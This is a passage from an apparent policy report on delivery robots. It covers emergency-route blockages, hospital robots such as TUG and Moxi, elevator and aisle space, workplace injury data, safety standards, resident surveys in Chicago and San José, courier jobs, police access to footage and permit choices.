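There is even less time to clear a robot from an emergency route. The Korea Daily's *Troublesome delivery robots damage gardens, snarl streets* reports that an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a delivery robot in Hollywood in January, delaying the transfer. Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots elsewhere that came face to face and stopped beside police and firefighters who were helping a man in apparent crisis. Because the robots were blocking each other, stopping could not determine which should go first.

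A shared fault can stop a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, slowing emergency services, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. Delivery robots are easier to move than cars. One firefighter might drag a 38 kg Starship robot aside, but moving a 68 kg Avride robot could take two firefighters away from their work.

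Operators can prepare for this by marking places where a robot must not wait, such as ramps, crossings, tracks, hydrants and fire station exits. A robot that has a problem in one of these places should move slowly to the nearest safe spot if its sensors show the way is clear. If it can't move, it should alert a supervisor at once instead of waiting 30 seconds to see whether it can find a route.

### Choosing a remedy

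| Remedy | Best against | Time to take effect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software update | A fault the company understands | Days to months | Situations nobody has thought of |
| Map restriction | Hazards that stay in one place | Hours | New or moving hazards |
| Weather suspension | Snow, ice and flooding | Hours, with a good forecast | Failures on ordinary days |
| Faster retrieval | Any stuck robot, whatever the cause | As soon as staff are in place | The first minutes, and collisions |

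After a crash like the one in West Town, operators should start with a map restriction because they can apply it before anyone has found the cause. Cities or their contractors know where the bus shelters are. The restriction won't help with a glass shop door or a café's windbreak, so the software and sensors still have to improve. A bad software update would spread a new fault across the fleet, so operators should try each update on a few robots first.

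Suspending service in bad weather would not have prevented either shelter crash, since it was only cold and cloudy. Suspensions work best with a threshold set in advance, such as a depth of snow or a flood warning, because a company deciding during a busy evening stands to lose orders if it stops. The operator must also stop taking orders early enough for the last robot to get back.

Faster retrieval helps whatever the reason a robot is stuck. Suppose 300 people an hour use a narrow sidewalk and one in 100 uses a wheelchair. If a robot blocks the sidewalk for 20 minutes, there is a 63% chance that at least one wheelchair user will arrive before it is cleared. If staff clear it in five minutes, the chance falls to 22%. But retrieval is slowest in a snowstorm, when more robots get stuck and the workers' vans do too, so an operator can't use fast retrieval to justify keeping its fleet out in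 the snow.

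## Robots in hospitals, hotels and restaurants

Hospitals, hotels and restaurants have more control over where their delivery robots work than a city has over a sidewalk. They can give the robots a map that rarely changes, train the staff, choose the routes and send the robots out only at quiet times. But patients, hotel guests, diners and children get no training, and they meet the robots in corridors and aisles that often have only one way through.

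Indoor robots also have to get through doors and ride elevators. In the United States, slow automatic doors opened by a push plate generally have to stay open for at least five seconds. A robot 1 m long that waits 3 m back so the door can't hit it, then drives through at 0.8 m/s, needs all five seconds. If it slows down for one person, the door starts to close on it.

### The same robot on two wards

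TUG, made by Aethon of Pittsburgh, is a hospital robot that hauls carts. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, more than two dozen TUGs at a University of California hospital in San Francisco move medicines, lab specimens, linen, trash and meals in loads of up to 1,000 pounds. At 1 m/s, a load that heavy has more than three times the kinetic energy of a Starship robot at full speed, so a low speed limit doesn't rule out a hard collision.

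In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnography to study how staff at one hospital got on with an autonomous delivery robot. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, summarizes the main contrast, which was between two wards. Staff on the cancer ward worked in a constant emergency and often broke off a task to take a patient to the operating room. The robot came at fixed hours, and if nobody was there to load its linen, the work didn't get done. Staff there thought of it as an inefficient colleague. On the postnatal ward, emergencies were rarer and a member of the maintenance staff was always there to load the linen. Staff there found the robot useful, even necessary.

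The robot behaved much the same on both wards, so its behavior alone can't explain the difference. The wards differed in patients, pace and staffing at once, and the study can't show which of these mattered most. Mutlu's work emphasized giving robots better social behavior, such as suitable speech, and Aethon was using the findings to improve its design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. Better social behavior might make the robot less annoying, but the cancer ward would still have had nobody to load it.

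### Moxi in Washington State

Moxi, the hospital robot that Serve now owns, is five feet tall, weighs 300 pounds and has one arm for pressing buttons and opening doors. MultiCare, a 13-hospital system in Washington State, had 14 of them in five hospitals at the peak of its pilot. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that they often got lost and went back and forth in front of elevators, unable to determine which one to take.

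The most serious event in the report happened at Tacoma General Hospital. A nurse was riding an elevator when a Moxi robot got on after her and "kind of wedged her into a corner". She couldn't get out until the robot left at its own floor, and then she had to ride back down. The account is second-hand, from a colleague who asked for anonymity, and mentions no injury. The nurse probably expected the robot to move out of the elevator and let her pass, as another passenger would. Neither Diligent Robotics, which makes Moxi, nor MultiCare mentions the event in the replies that Proof News quotes. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said MultiCare had helped the company "refine elevator integration".

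A robot can also cause harm by failing to deliver on time. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, said she and her colleagues didn't send blood samples with Moxi because they feared the samples would reach the lab too late. Staff would then have had to draw the blood again, delaying care for critically ill patients. They already had pneumatic tubes for small items. Thomaz replied that Moxi handles bulkier loads and deliveries with several stops.

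The nurses' union WSNA said in *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* that the robots "often got in the way" and needed an escort between floors. The later article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* calls them a "tripping hazard", but it quotes only complaints that they were annoying and got in the way, so the phrase is weak evidence that anyone tripped.

The union had its own interest in the story, because Moxi arrived during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for more staff. One nurse said the purchase showed that robots "were worth spending money on; the nurses weren't." However, the union had earlier said that it did not oppose Moxi in principle and wanted nurses to have a say, according to WSNA's *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day*.

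Good Samaritan stopped using its robots in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025, when management told staff that use "was not extensive". MultiCare said the cost didn't match the use. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi about their programs. Five said they were still running them, and the others didn't reply. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, found 19 Reddit users who described working with Moxi, all negatively. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so the posts aren't reliable evidence of what most staff think.

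### 48,600 deliveries in Delaware

*Charting Nurse-led Innovation*, a 2025 account by the Delaware health system ChristianaCare, covers three Moxi robots that worked between April 2022 and August 2025 in a hospital with nine floors, 43 elevator bays and more than 2,000 doors. They made more than 48,600 deliveries and traveled 8,300 miles.

That is about 275 m per delivery, or less than six minutes of driving at 0.8 m/s. The average delivery took 38 minutes. The robots therefore spent most of each delivery waiting for an elevator, a door or someone to load or empty a drawer, so people in the corridor would mostly encounter them parked. US codes generally call for corridors eight feet wide where staff move patients in beds. With a 30-inch stretcher against one wall and a 24-inch robot stopped at the other, 42 inches remain, barely enough for a bed.

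Attendants with remote controls helped the robots through elevators and manual doors. At first each robot had its own attendant, but by 2024 a single attendant covered all three robots from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. Deliveries with an attendant's help were about five minutes faster on average and had fewer extreme delays. From April 2024 the robots could ride elevators alone, but only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m.

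Nurses ran the project, and some were co-investigators on a study that observed 89 deliveries. They found that nurses mostly received items and seldom requested them, although the project was meant to save nurses time. Pharmacy, radiology and the equipment room sent the most. Nurses who needed a missing item used to walk to the next unit and borrow it, which took about three minutes. With a robot, one nurse had to phone another, who had to stop work, call the robot, wait for it and load it, which might take fifteen minutes.

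Nurses also thought the robots were too slow for urgent equipment such as pain-relief pumps, even after software began sending them out automatically when a doctor placed an order. When insulin arrived at a central desk, nurses sometimes had to search for it. Much as on Mutlu and Forlizzi's cancer ward, the robot changed who did the carrying, but nurses still had to wait for items and look for them.

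ChristianaCare's team also logged the place, cause and proposed fix of each problem and reviewed the log every week. Cities lack this kind of record. Staff retraced routes on foot to compare times and found long pauses at doorways that the robots' logs did not show. They then changed door timers and badge readers. The hospital kept two robots, mainly for equipment and pharmacy runs. It has an interest in presenting its program well, but it is frank about the robots' limits and admits that it promised nurses too much.

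Georgadarellis et al. (2026) studied nurses at work on hospital units and likewise concluded that wider use of robots depends on whether they fit clinical workflows and on settling who is accountable for them.

### Hotel robots and shared elevators

Relay, a hotel robot from California, began delivering at a hotel in Cupertino in 2014. Front desk staff put a toothbrush or a snack under its lid and enter the room number. The robot calls the elevator over the building's network, rides up, and phones the room when it arrives. The guest who placed the order expects the robot, but bystanders in the corridor and elevator may not.

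The elevator is the tightest space on the route. US accessibility rules allow, among other sizes, a car 68 inches wide and 51 inches deep. In a car that size, a robot 22 inches wide that stops in the middle leaves 23 inches on each side, too little for a wheelchair, which needs about 30. If the robot stands against a side wall, it leaves 46 inches, enough for a wheelchair user to share the ride. A robot that boards last can also trap whoever is behind it, as happened in Tacoma.

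A hotel could have its robots take only empty elevators. If half of the elevators that arrive are empty, a robot waits for two on average. At checkout time, when perhaps one in ten is empty, it waits in the lobby for ten on average. It may be better for the robot to ride with people, get out at any floor where someone behind it wants to leave, and then board again.

People who work in one building have time to get used to a robot, unlike hotel guests. For *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (2012), Lee, Kiesler and colleagues ran a snack delivery robot in an office for four months. Employees built its visits into their routines and became polite to it, protective of it and sometimes jealous of the attention it gave others.

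### Hot food and narrow aisles

Restaurant robots move among seated people who may suddenly push back a chair or reach out an arm. Pudu, Keenon and Bear Robotics sell versions of the open-shelf robot described at the start. Pudu's BellaBot also has a cat's face that reacts to patting, which may draw children toward a machine carrying hot food.

A restaurant robot can injure someone without touching them if it spills hot soup when it brakes. Water at 150°F can cause a severe burn in about two seconds. As the robot slows, the soup's surface tilts, with a slope equal to the braking rate divided by gravitational acceleration. The table is for a bowl 16 cm across on a robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a half-second delay before braking.

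| Braking rate | Distance to stop | Rise of the soup at the rim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 1.6 cm |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 m | 0.8 cm |
| 0.5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 0.4 cm |

The first wave can rise to about twice these heights. A robot that brakes hard enough to avoid a running child may therefore spill soup on the child, but gentler braking may not stop it in time. Driving slowly avoids this problem, because at 0.6 m/s even the gentlest braking stops the robot within 0.7 m.

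A 22-inch-wide robot in a 36-inch aisle, the usual minimum width for accessibility, leaves 14 inches, which is too narrow for a wheelchair to pass. A wheelchair user who meets the robot head-on has to back up unless the robot does. A restaurant manager can prevent this by keeping the robot out of any aisle that is the only accessible route to a table or restroom.

The public record of robot injuries to hotel guests and diners is thin because no US agency collects reports of them, as is also the case with sidewalk robots. A diner with a scalded hand complains to the manager, who may offer a free meal or pass the complaint to an insurer, so an absence of news stories would be weak evidence that such burns are rare.

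### Queues, doorways and helping hands

Indoor robots can cause problems without hitting anyone. Brown and colleagues filmed an airport cleaning robot that was sweeping near an empty gate when a plane arrived and its passengers came out. The robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley and obstructed the crowd until a cleaning supervisor drove it away. Its sensors could detect only the people already there, but the airport knew when the plane was due and could have kept the robot away from the gate.

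Another clip shows a robot heading for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled and then drove around them. Its software treated the gap as free floor, while the people knew that it was part of a queue and led only to the counter. At the toilets, a robot drove between travelers and their bags and then stopped in front of the door. A delivery robot could make the same mistakes at a hospital pharmacy window or a hotel reception desk.

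The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the airport considered them a success. Brown and colleagues argue that small frustrations add up and that cleaners did a lot of unseen work to prevent problems, including taking over by hand. The researchers chose the clips for what they revealed about movement, so the clips cannot show how common the problems were.

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel et al., 2026) advises research teams to visit a site in person and match the robot to it before starting. Its 48 topics come from experience rather than tests, but a visit at the right time of day would reveal a problem like the one at the airport gate.

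People also try to help indoor robots that fail, and the help can go wrong. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a stationary coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make random mistakes, such as brewing without a cup, and it also made unplanned ones. Forty-nine people used it in 39 visits, and it made 43 errors.

People reacted visibly to 42 of the 43 errors, usually by smiling, talking or leaning in. In 19 cases they physically helped the robot. Some helped incorrectly and caused another error, because the robot couldn't recognize what they had done. The arm paused whenever a camera detected a hand in its working area. This may not protect a curious child who leans in, because another part of the body could enter the area before a hand does.

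Some users also thought the robot had made a mistake when it gripped cups tightly, which it was designed to do. Three of the seven returning users reacted when it got something right that it had earlier got wrong, because they had learned to expect the failure.

The researchers hope robots could use such reactions to detect their own mistakes. People took 19 seconds on average to react, although a few very late reactions raised the average. This is far too slow to prevent a collision, since a robot moving at 1 m/s would have gone 19 m, but it could help a stuck robot detect that it is in the way. The participants were customers who had chosen to step over a taped line and order coffee. Someone squeezing past a stalled robot on the way to a hospital bed might be less good-humored.

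### Injuries to employees

Records of workplace incidents cover robots better than any records of incidents involving the public, but they count only people at work. Factories and warehouses have long used automated guided vehicles (AGVs), driverless trucks that move pallets along set routes.

| Record | Injuries or accidents with robots | Those closest to delivery robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 23 with mobile robots |
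| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 64 with mobile robots; 12 in healthcare |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 14 in services and construction together |

The US figures come from *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which uses employers' reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet, while fixed robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Employers must report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital, so a broken toe that needs no admission need not be reported. The federal reports also leave out states that run their own programs, including Washington, so even a serious injury at Tacoma General would not have appeared.

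*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of injuries, since workers can claim for minor ones too. The 12 healthcare claims cost $24,175 each on average, about three times the average for all robot claims, but they may include injuries from surgical or other machines. The researchers point to rising claims in the service sector, but the rise was from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, which could easily be chance. Of the 158 service claims, 114 came from temporary staffing agencies, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing. All other services had 44 claims in 20 years, and the data end before restaurant robots were common.

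*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that more than 95% of industrial robot accidents in South Korea occurred in manufacturing, where most of the robots were. According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, Washington's program finds cases by searching its injury data by keyword, and a standard classification would make them easier to find.

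One accident involving an automated guided vehicle (AGV) is especially relevant to hospitals and hotels. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, which relies on an OSHA report, describes how a woman was injured on May 24, 2019, while labeling pallets beside an AGV. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she stood until someone changed it to "free". The AGV then set down a pallet of tile there, pinning her between two pallets. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the machine, but it failed. She went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

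The vehicle did what its new map allowed, so the immediate cause was a decision by staff. If the woman knew that the AGV had never come to that spot, her experience of the machine may have made her less careful. Hospital staff also learn where a robot turns and waits, and what they have learned about a corridor becomes unreliable when the manager changes the map. Managers should treat a map change like a change to a fire exit, tell staff before it takes effect, and have someone walk the new route with the robot on its first trips.

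In June 2021 an employee was working on one automated guided vehicle (AGV) when a second approached and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. A nurse or waiter who bends down to free a stuck robot faces the same risk if the building has several robots. The fleet software should close that stretch of corridor to the other robots as soon as one reports a fault.

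### What the safety standards ask for

Safety standards for robots are mostly voluntary, but buyers, insurers and courts use them to judge whether a maker took reasonable care. Suresh and colleagues describe the two main US standards for industrial robots, R15.06 (general) and R15.08 (mobile robots), and say that robot standards focus mainly on manufacturing. Other standards cover robots used around the public.

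| Standard | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R15.08 | Makers, installers and users of industrial mobile robots | Assess and reduce the risks of robots moving near workers |
| ISO 13482 | Makers of personal care robots, including robots that fetch and carry | Assess risks to the people around the robot and design them out where possible |
| UL 3300 | Makers of service and entertainment robots for homes and businesses | Electrical, mechanical and movement safety around untrained people |
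| ISO 31101 | Organizations that provide services using robots | A management system: risk assessment, competent staff, response to incidents |

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the most relevant standard for unexpected behavior. It covers hazards including wrong decisions by the robot, navigation errors and people failing to notice the robot. The maker has to reduce each risk by design first, then by protective measures such as sensors that stop the robot, and only then by instructions and warnings. Instructions don't protect a hotel guest who hasn't read them, so a maker selling robots for public buildings has to reduce the risk through the first two steps.

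The standard mostly leaves the robot's safe speed and braking to the maker's risk assessment, so a certificate depends on what the maker assumed about the building. A robot that is safe among adults in a corridor may not be safe carrying soup through a family restaurant. A manager should ask which users, loads and floors the assessment covered, and whether it included a shared elevator.

ISO 31101, published in 2023, sets requirements for a safety management system run by the organization using the robot, such as a hospital, rather than by its maker. It covers who is responsible for the robot, what training staff need and what happens after an accident. ChristianaCare's weekly log, with a named person or team for each fault, is close to what such a system needs. A small restaurant that leases two robots is unlikely to set one up unless the supplier does it.

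Staff should also test the emergency stop regularly, since the one in the 2019 accident failed when a coworker needed it. On a robot used around the public, the button has to be where a stranger would find it, so children can easily press it too. That risk is usually acceptable, provided the robot then stays still until a staff member has checked the floor around it and restarted it.

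## Asking residents and understanding their objections

A hospital can ask its nurses about a robot before leasing one. Sidewalks aren't managed that way, so most people first learn about delivery robots when one rolls toward them. A city or operator that wants to know what people expect before then has to ask them.

Four US local governments asked residents about delivery robots in 2021. City officials often lack direct experience of the robots, according to Knight Foundation's *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology*. The foundation, a US charity, funded pilots in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County. Kiwibot supplied the robots and helped run events for residents. Howell, Steckler and Larco described the results in *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose*. The robots completed 3,000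 trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents, according to Carey (2022), in *Pilot results*. But one robot had run into a seated café customer in Pittsburgh, so the incident count either missed that collision or didn't treat a seated person as a pedestrian.

San José's method is easy to copy. *Robots Among Us* describes how the city wrote the questions and graduate students asked them. The students surveyed 82 people on the street, then interviewed 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organizations for about half an hour each. In the street survey, more than 90% of people reacted positively and more than 80% felt safe around the robots, though many had never seen one. In the longer interviews, people raised concerns about blocked access for disabled people, cameras and delivery jobs. Chicago residents raised the same objections four years later, so about 20 hours of interviews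 would have warned that city about them.

### The survey in Chicago's 1st Ward

Chicago approved its robot pilot in 2022, but several City Council members surveyed their residents only after the robots had arrived. Two of them, Bennett Lawson and Angela Clay, sent out surveys in November 2025, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). Daniel La Spata, whose 1st Ward includes parts of Wicker Park and Logan Square, had temporarily kept Serve out while officials learned more. Coco already served a small area on the ward's eastern side, and both companies wanted to expand.

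La Spata held an online meeting with the companies and residents on February 2, 2026. Residents asked about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety, according to Wilkins in *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. Serve's director of government affairs, Yariel Diaz, replied that robot delivery was optional for customers: "It is not a mandate." That is true for the person ordering, who can choose a human courier, but people walking past the restaurant can't choose whether robots use the sidewalk.

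La Spata's office then ran an online survey that received about 500 responses. On February 10, La Spata (2026) told residents in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. He let Coco stay east of Wood Street and said neither company would expand further into the ward. This was a refusal to expand, not the ban described in Wilkins' headline.

The 500 respondents chose to answer, and strong opponents were probably more likely to do so than other residents. The true figure for the ward could therefore differ from 83.7% by more than the margin of about three points that would be likely with a random sample. The table gives the share of the whole ward that would be strongly opposed under different assumptions.

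| How much likelier strong opponents were to answer | Share of the ward strongly opposed |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 84% |
| 5 times | 51% |
| 10 times | 34% |
| 20 times | 20% |

A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so fewer than one in a hundred answered the survey, and even the last row is possible. The survey cannot show what most of the ward thought, but more than 400 people objected strongly, which is a good reason for an alderman to hesitate. La Spata's decision also made sense given this evidence, because he could reverse it later and it took nothing from Coco's existing customers.

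### A petition and some polls

Josh Robertson's citywide petition, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, began in summer 2025. It asks for a pause until the city has released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing on them and the effects on jobs, and set clear rules, though 404 Media described it as a request for a ban.

The petition had about 3,700 signatures by March 20, 2026, two days before the first bus shelter crash. By June it had passed 4,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stop Immediately*, so two crashes that made national news seem to have added only a few hundred names. The total is about one Chicagoan in 700. Signers came from more than 55 ZIP codes, although neither company was serving the South Side in February, so some of them were probably objecting to the idea of the robots or to what they expected to happen. A petition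 also doesn't count people who disagree with it.

Polling companies try to reach a broader mix of people. *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025), on the website of radio station Alice 96.5, summarizes a national poll. YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered* covers US online shoppers, and YouGov asked British shoppers too. Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating* covers a much narrower group, Starship's own campus market, which the company surveyed itself.

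| Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Americans in a national poll, 2025 | 40% think delivery robots are a good thing, 35% are opposed, 25% have no opinion |
| More than 1,200 US online shoppers, 2025 | About 20% feel very negative about robots delivering packages |
| More than 1,700 British online shoppers, 2025 | 37% feel somewhat or very negative |
| 82 people on the street in San José, 2021 | More than 90% reacted positively |
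| Starship's campus survey | 97% approve |
| About 500 people in the 1st Ward, 2026 | 83.7% strongly oppose expansion |

The national poll is the best guide to general opinion, but only one American in 11 had seen a delivery robot, so most respondents were judging something they had never seen. It also found that 61% would prefer a human courier and 5% a robot, while the rest had no preference. Many people who call the robots a good thing evidently don't want one to deliver their own food.

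A city could get a better answer by writing to randomly chosen addresses near the planned routes. About 400 replies would give a margin of error of five percentage points, although people who ignore the letter may differ from those who answer. Asking again three months after launch would show whether meeting the robots had changed people's minds, and it might have made them less favorable. A Lincoln Park mother of two told the Chicago Sun-Times that she first found Coco's robots "kind of cute" but soured on them as their numbers grew.

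### Glendale, where the robots came first

Delivery robots were operating in Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, before its leaders had discussed them. In just over a year, Serve made over 17,000 deliveries there from more than 170 restaurants, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. Serve said it works with cities before launching but acknowledged that Glendale's leaders had been caught off guard. The mayor called for a moratorium. Councilmember Ara Najarian saw no problem, saying "everyone's happy, they're not causing accidents".

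This lapse may have been unusual. Fast Company writer Ainsley Harris told NPR (2026) that robot companies had learned from the backlash against shared electric scooters and now talk to local governments early.

The 17,000 deliveries support both sides in Glendale. A fleet that caused serious trouble every week would probably have come to the council's attention sooner. But the city lost its chance to find out, before the robots came, how people used the sidewalks and what they expected. Serve said more than 99% of its deliveries went without a hitch, which could still mean nearly 170 had one. If a hitch means a late or failed order, the figure doesn't count people who had to step off the sidewalk.

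The owner of a salad shop in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that he took part in robot deliveries mainly for the free publicity, because people saw his sticker on the robot. Some owners were glad to have less friction with human riders, but some shops stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy. One person told ABC7 Chicago that several robots sometimes waited outside a Lincoln Park restaurant and took up much of the sidewalk (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*).

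Serve took more care before expanding to Chicago's South Side. It held an event where residents asked questions and saw the robots, including one decorated by a local artist, according to Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*. But Serve had already planned the expansion, so it was easier for residents to influence how the robots were introduced than whether they came at all.

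### Danger, blocked paths and private use

People object to delivery robots for several reasons, and a remedy for one objection often does nothing for another. Those who fear collisions want slower robots and published incident rates, while those who fear blocked paths want fewer robots and wider sidewalks. One mother in Lincoln Park, who walks with a stroller, a dog and a child on a bike, says more robots on narrow sidewalks mean more to watch for. That extra vigilance is a real burden, but it would not appear in an incident report.

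Making the robots safer would not satisfy people who object to private companies using public space. Robertson told the Chicago Sun-Times that sidewalks "should remain people-first". Coco's cofounder Zach Rash told the New York Review of Architecture that people and robots "need to coexist on the sidewalks". Cheon and Shin call the way pedestrians in Seoul made room for the robots "robot privilege". La Spata asked what the city and its residents gained in return.

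Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ that without the robot, the same burrito would arrive in a car or truck. That is a good argument if the robot replaces a car, but some of the people interviewed in San José pointed out that a robot replacing a bicycle courier takes up sidewalk space without reducing traffic. The delivery apps know which vehicles their couriers use, so they could publish how many short trips in a neighborhood were made by car before the robots arrived.

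### Courier jobs

Couriers disagree about whether robots are taking their work. Julia Roggiero, who delivers food in Los Angeles, told The Spokesman-Review that she used to get five or six requests an hour and now gets one or two, three at most. More couriers or fewer orders could also explain the drop. A courier at Cut Cats, a Chicago bicycle delivery company, said robots had not been a problem so far but could become one if the apps ran their own. Riders in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that they didn't see the robots as competitors. They said the robots were too slow and had small wheels, and they doubted the robots could work in rain.

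Robots delivered nearly 28,000 orders in Chicago in 2025. At two deliveries an hour, couriers would have needed roughly 14,000 hours to deliver them, or about seven full-time jobs. The number of jobs must be higher now, because Serve only arrived that September. It is tiny for a city of Chicago's size, but couriers who work only the blocks where robots are concentrated could lose much more work than the average courier.

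Cheon and Shin argue that robots mostly move work from one person to another. A rider checks the order, balances odd-shaped items and carries it out. With a robot, shop staff had to watch a separate app, split large orders between machines and open the lid promptly, or "the app keeps beeping and we get a call". Serve says the robots create jobs in remote assistance, fleet operations and maintenance. That may be true, but couriers who lose orders won't necessarily get those jobs, and shop staff may get no extra pay for their added work. The study's two weeks of fieldwork show who takes on the work but are too short to measure how many jobs disappear.

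People's opinions of robots also depend on the role they think the robots will play. In a 2018 survey, Americans liked delivery robots more if the robots would help mail carriers (USPS OIG, *Public Perception of Delivery Robots in the United States*). Semafor reports that most people are comfortable with robots in stock rooms and loading docks, but only 39% are comfortable with them at a self-checkout. People may be even less comfortable with robots on sidewalks, which are harder to avoid than checkouts.

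### Cameras and the police

In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. The robot got away by itself, and police arrested the men. A Serve employee emailed the robot's video to the police in March, and in July, after a subpoena, the company uploaded footage and a letter stating what the robot cost. A court convicted the men, according to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*.

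Few people would object to the victim of a theft giving the police a video of it, but what other footage the police could get is a harder question. Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"* (2023) reports that the Los Angeles Police Department said it received footage only when the robot company was the victim of a crime. That statement describes past practice and doesn't bind anyone. Serve's privacy policy at the time was broader, allowing the company to share information when it thought this necessary to protect itself, people who interacted with it or the public.

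Serve said it routinely deleted camera footage unless there were compelling safety or security concerns, but didn't say how soon. Its policy dated from 2021 and dealt mainly with customers, not passersby. Its chief executive had just published a promise not to use the robots for surveillance. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, wondered whether the company would refuse a police request to watch a particular area. 404 Media found no such request, but the emails it obtained showed both Serve and Coco seeking contact with the police about people who attacked or blocked their robots. The police withheld any incident reports and complaints, the MuckRock file shows, so outsiders can't check for other cases.

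San José barred Kiwibot's robots from recording anything during its pilot, but people interviewed there still worried about the cameras, probably because nobody had told them about the rule. A notice on the robot would reach more of them than a clause in a permit. A total ban on recording would also prevent robots from capturing the best evidence of how they hit someone. A better rule would require operators to delete ordinary footage within days and keep only the minutes around a collision, an emergency stop or a complaint.

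### Protest, play or theft

The Government Technology article on Chicago's robots gives no motive for the flipping of three Serve robots in December 2025. The petition was growing that month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the flips were a protest.

People interfere with robots for at least four reasons:

- To steal the robot or its cargo, as in Hollywood.
- To play or explore. In San José, the second most common reaction to a robot, after taking pictures, was to get in its way, by accident or on purpose. Nobody threw anything at the robots or vandalized them.
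- To protest or make a joke. In Philadelphia, someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on an Uber Eats robot during an incident in which somebody sat on it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. That could be either.
- To get it out of the way, or in self-defense, as when Li Gordon-Washington kicked the robot that had bumped into her.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026) reports that people in Philadelphia have kicked, blocked, toppled and mounted the robots. The city's police said they could charge vandals with criminal mischief or issue a code violation, depending on the damage and the circumstances.

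Operators also need to know what led to an attack. Prosecution may deter thieves, but it won't help if people keep shoving robots away from the same narrow corner. An operator could check the 30 seconds of video before each flip or kick for signs that the robot had blocked, followed or touched the person. If this happens often, the operator should change the route or the software before calling the police. Whatever the motive, someone has to collect an overturned robot quickly because it is an obstacle for wheelchair users.

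### What to ask beforehand

The checklist by Liang and colleagues is for research teams, but much of it also suits a delivery fleet. It covers the robot, the people who meet it and the public place at each stage (before, during and after). It advises teams, before a launch, to get approval from whoever runs the site, keep emergency exits clear, plan how to protect data and inform the public. Teams should also give people a way to contact them, for example to have their data removed, and prepare an answer to "What is the robot doing?"

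Informing people isn't the same as asking them, so a city should add questions of its own.

| Whom to ask | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| People who walk there | If a robot comes toward you on a narrow sidewalk, who should move, and to which side? |
| Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians | On which blocks could you not get past a stopped robot? |
| Cleaners, couriers and security guards | What is on this sidewalk at the hours when the robots would run? |
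| Restaurant staff | Who will carry orders out during the dinner rush? |
| Firefighters and police | How would you get a robot moved in a hurry? |
| The operator | How long do you keep video, and who can get it? |

The answers to the first question are predictions that the city can compare with what the robot does in a trial on the same block. If most people expect it to move to their left but it stops instead, the operator can change the robot's behavior or tell people what it will do before they have to guess.

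Asking won't uncover every problem. Someone who helped write the checklist used it to plan a trial in a university building, but more people came through than expected, the robot moved more than planned and one of its motors overheated. The team had to let it cool down before restarting the robot. A city should therefore ask residents the same questions again once the robots are running, when they can answer from experience.

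## Choosing permit conditions, moratoria or bans

A public body can ban delivery robots, stop them temporarily with a moratorium, or allow them under a permit. How well a permit works depends on its conditions, and each condition guards against only some failures.

### Who gets to decide

A US city can choose among these options only if state law allows it. By December 2021, 21 states had legalized sidewalk robots in some form (Wessling, 2021, *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots*). Virginia was the first, in 2017, and now allows 10 mph on sidewalks. Pennsylvania's 2020 law treats the robots as pedestrians and allows 12 mph. Such laws often stop cities from banning robots or setting stricter limits. Pennsylvania's transportation department (PennDOT) regulates operators there, so Philadelphia probably couldn't impose a 5 mph limit on its own.

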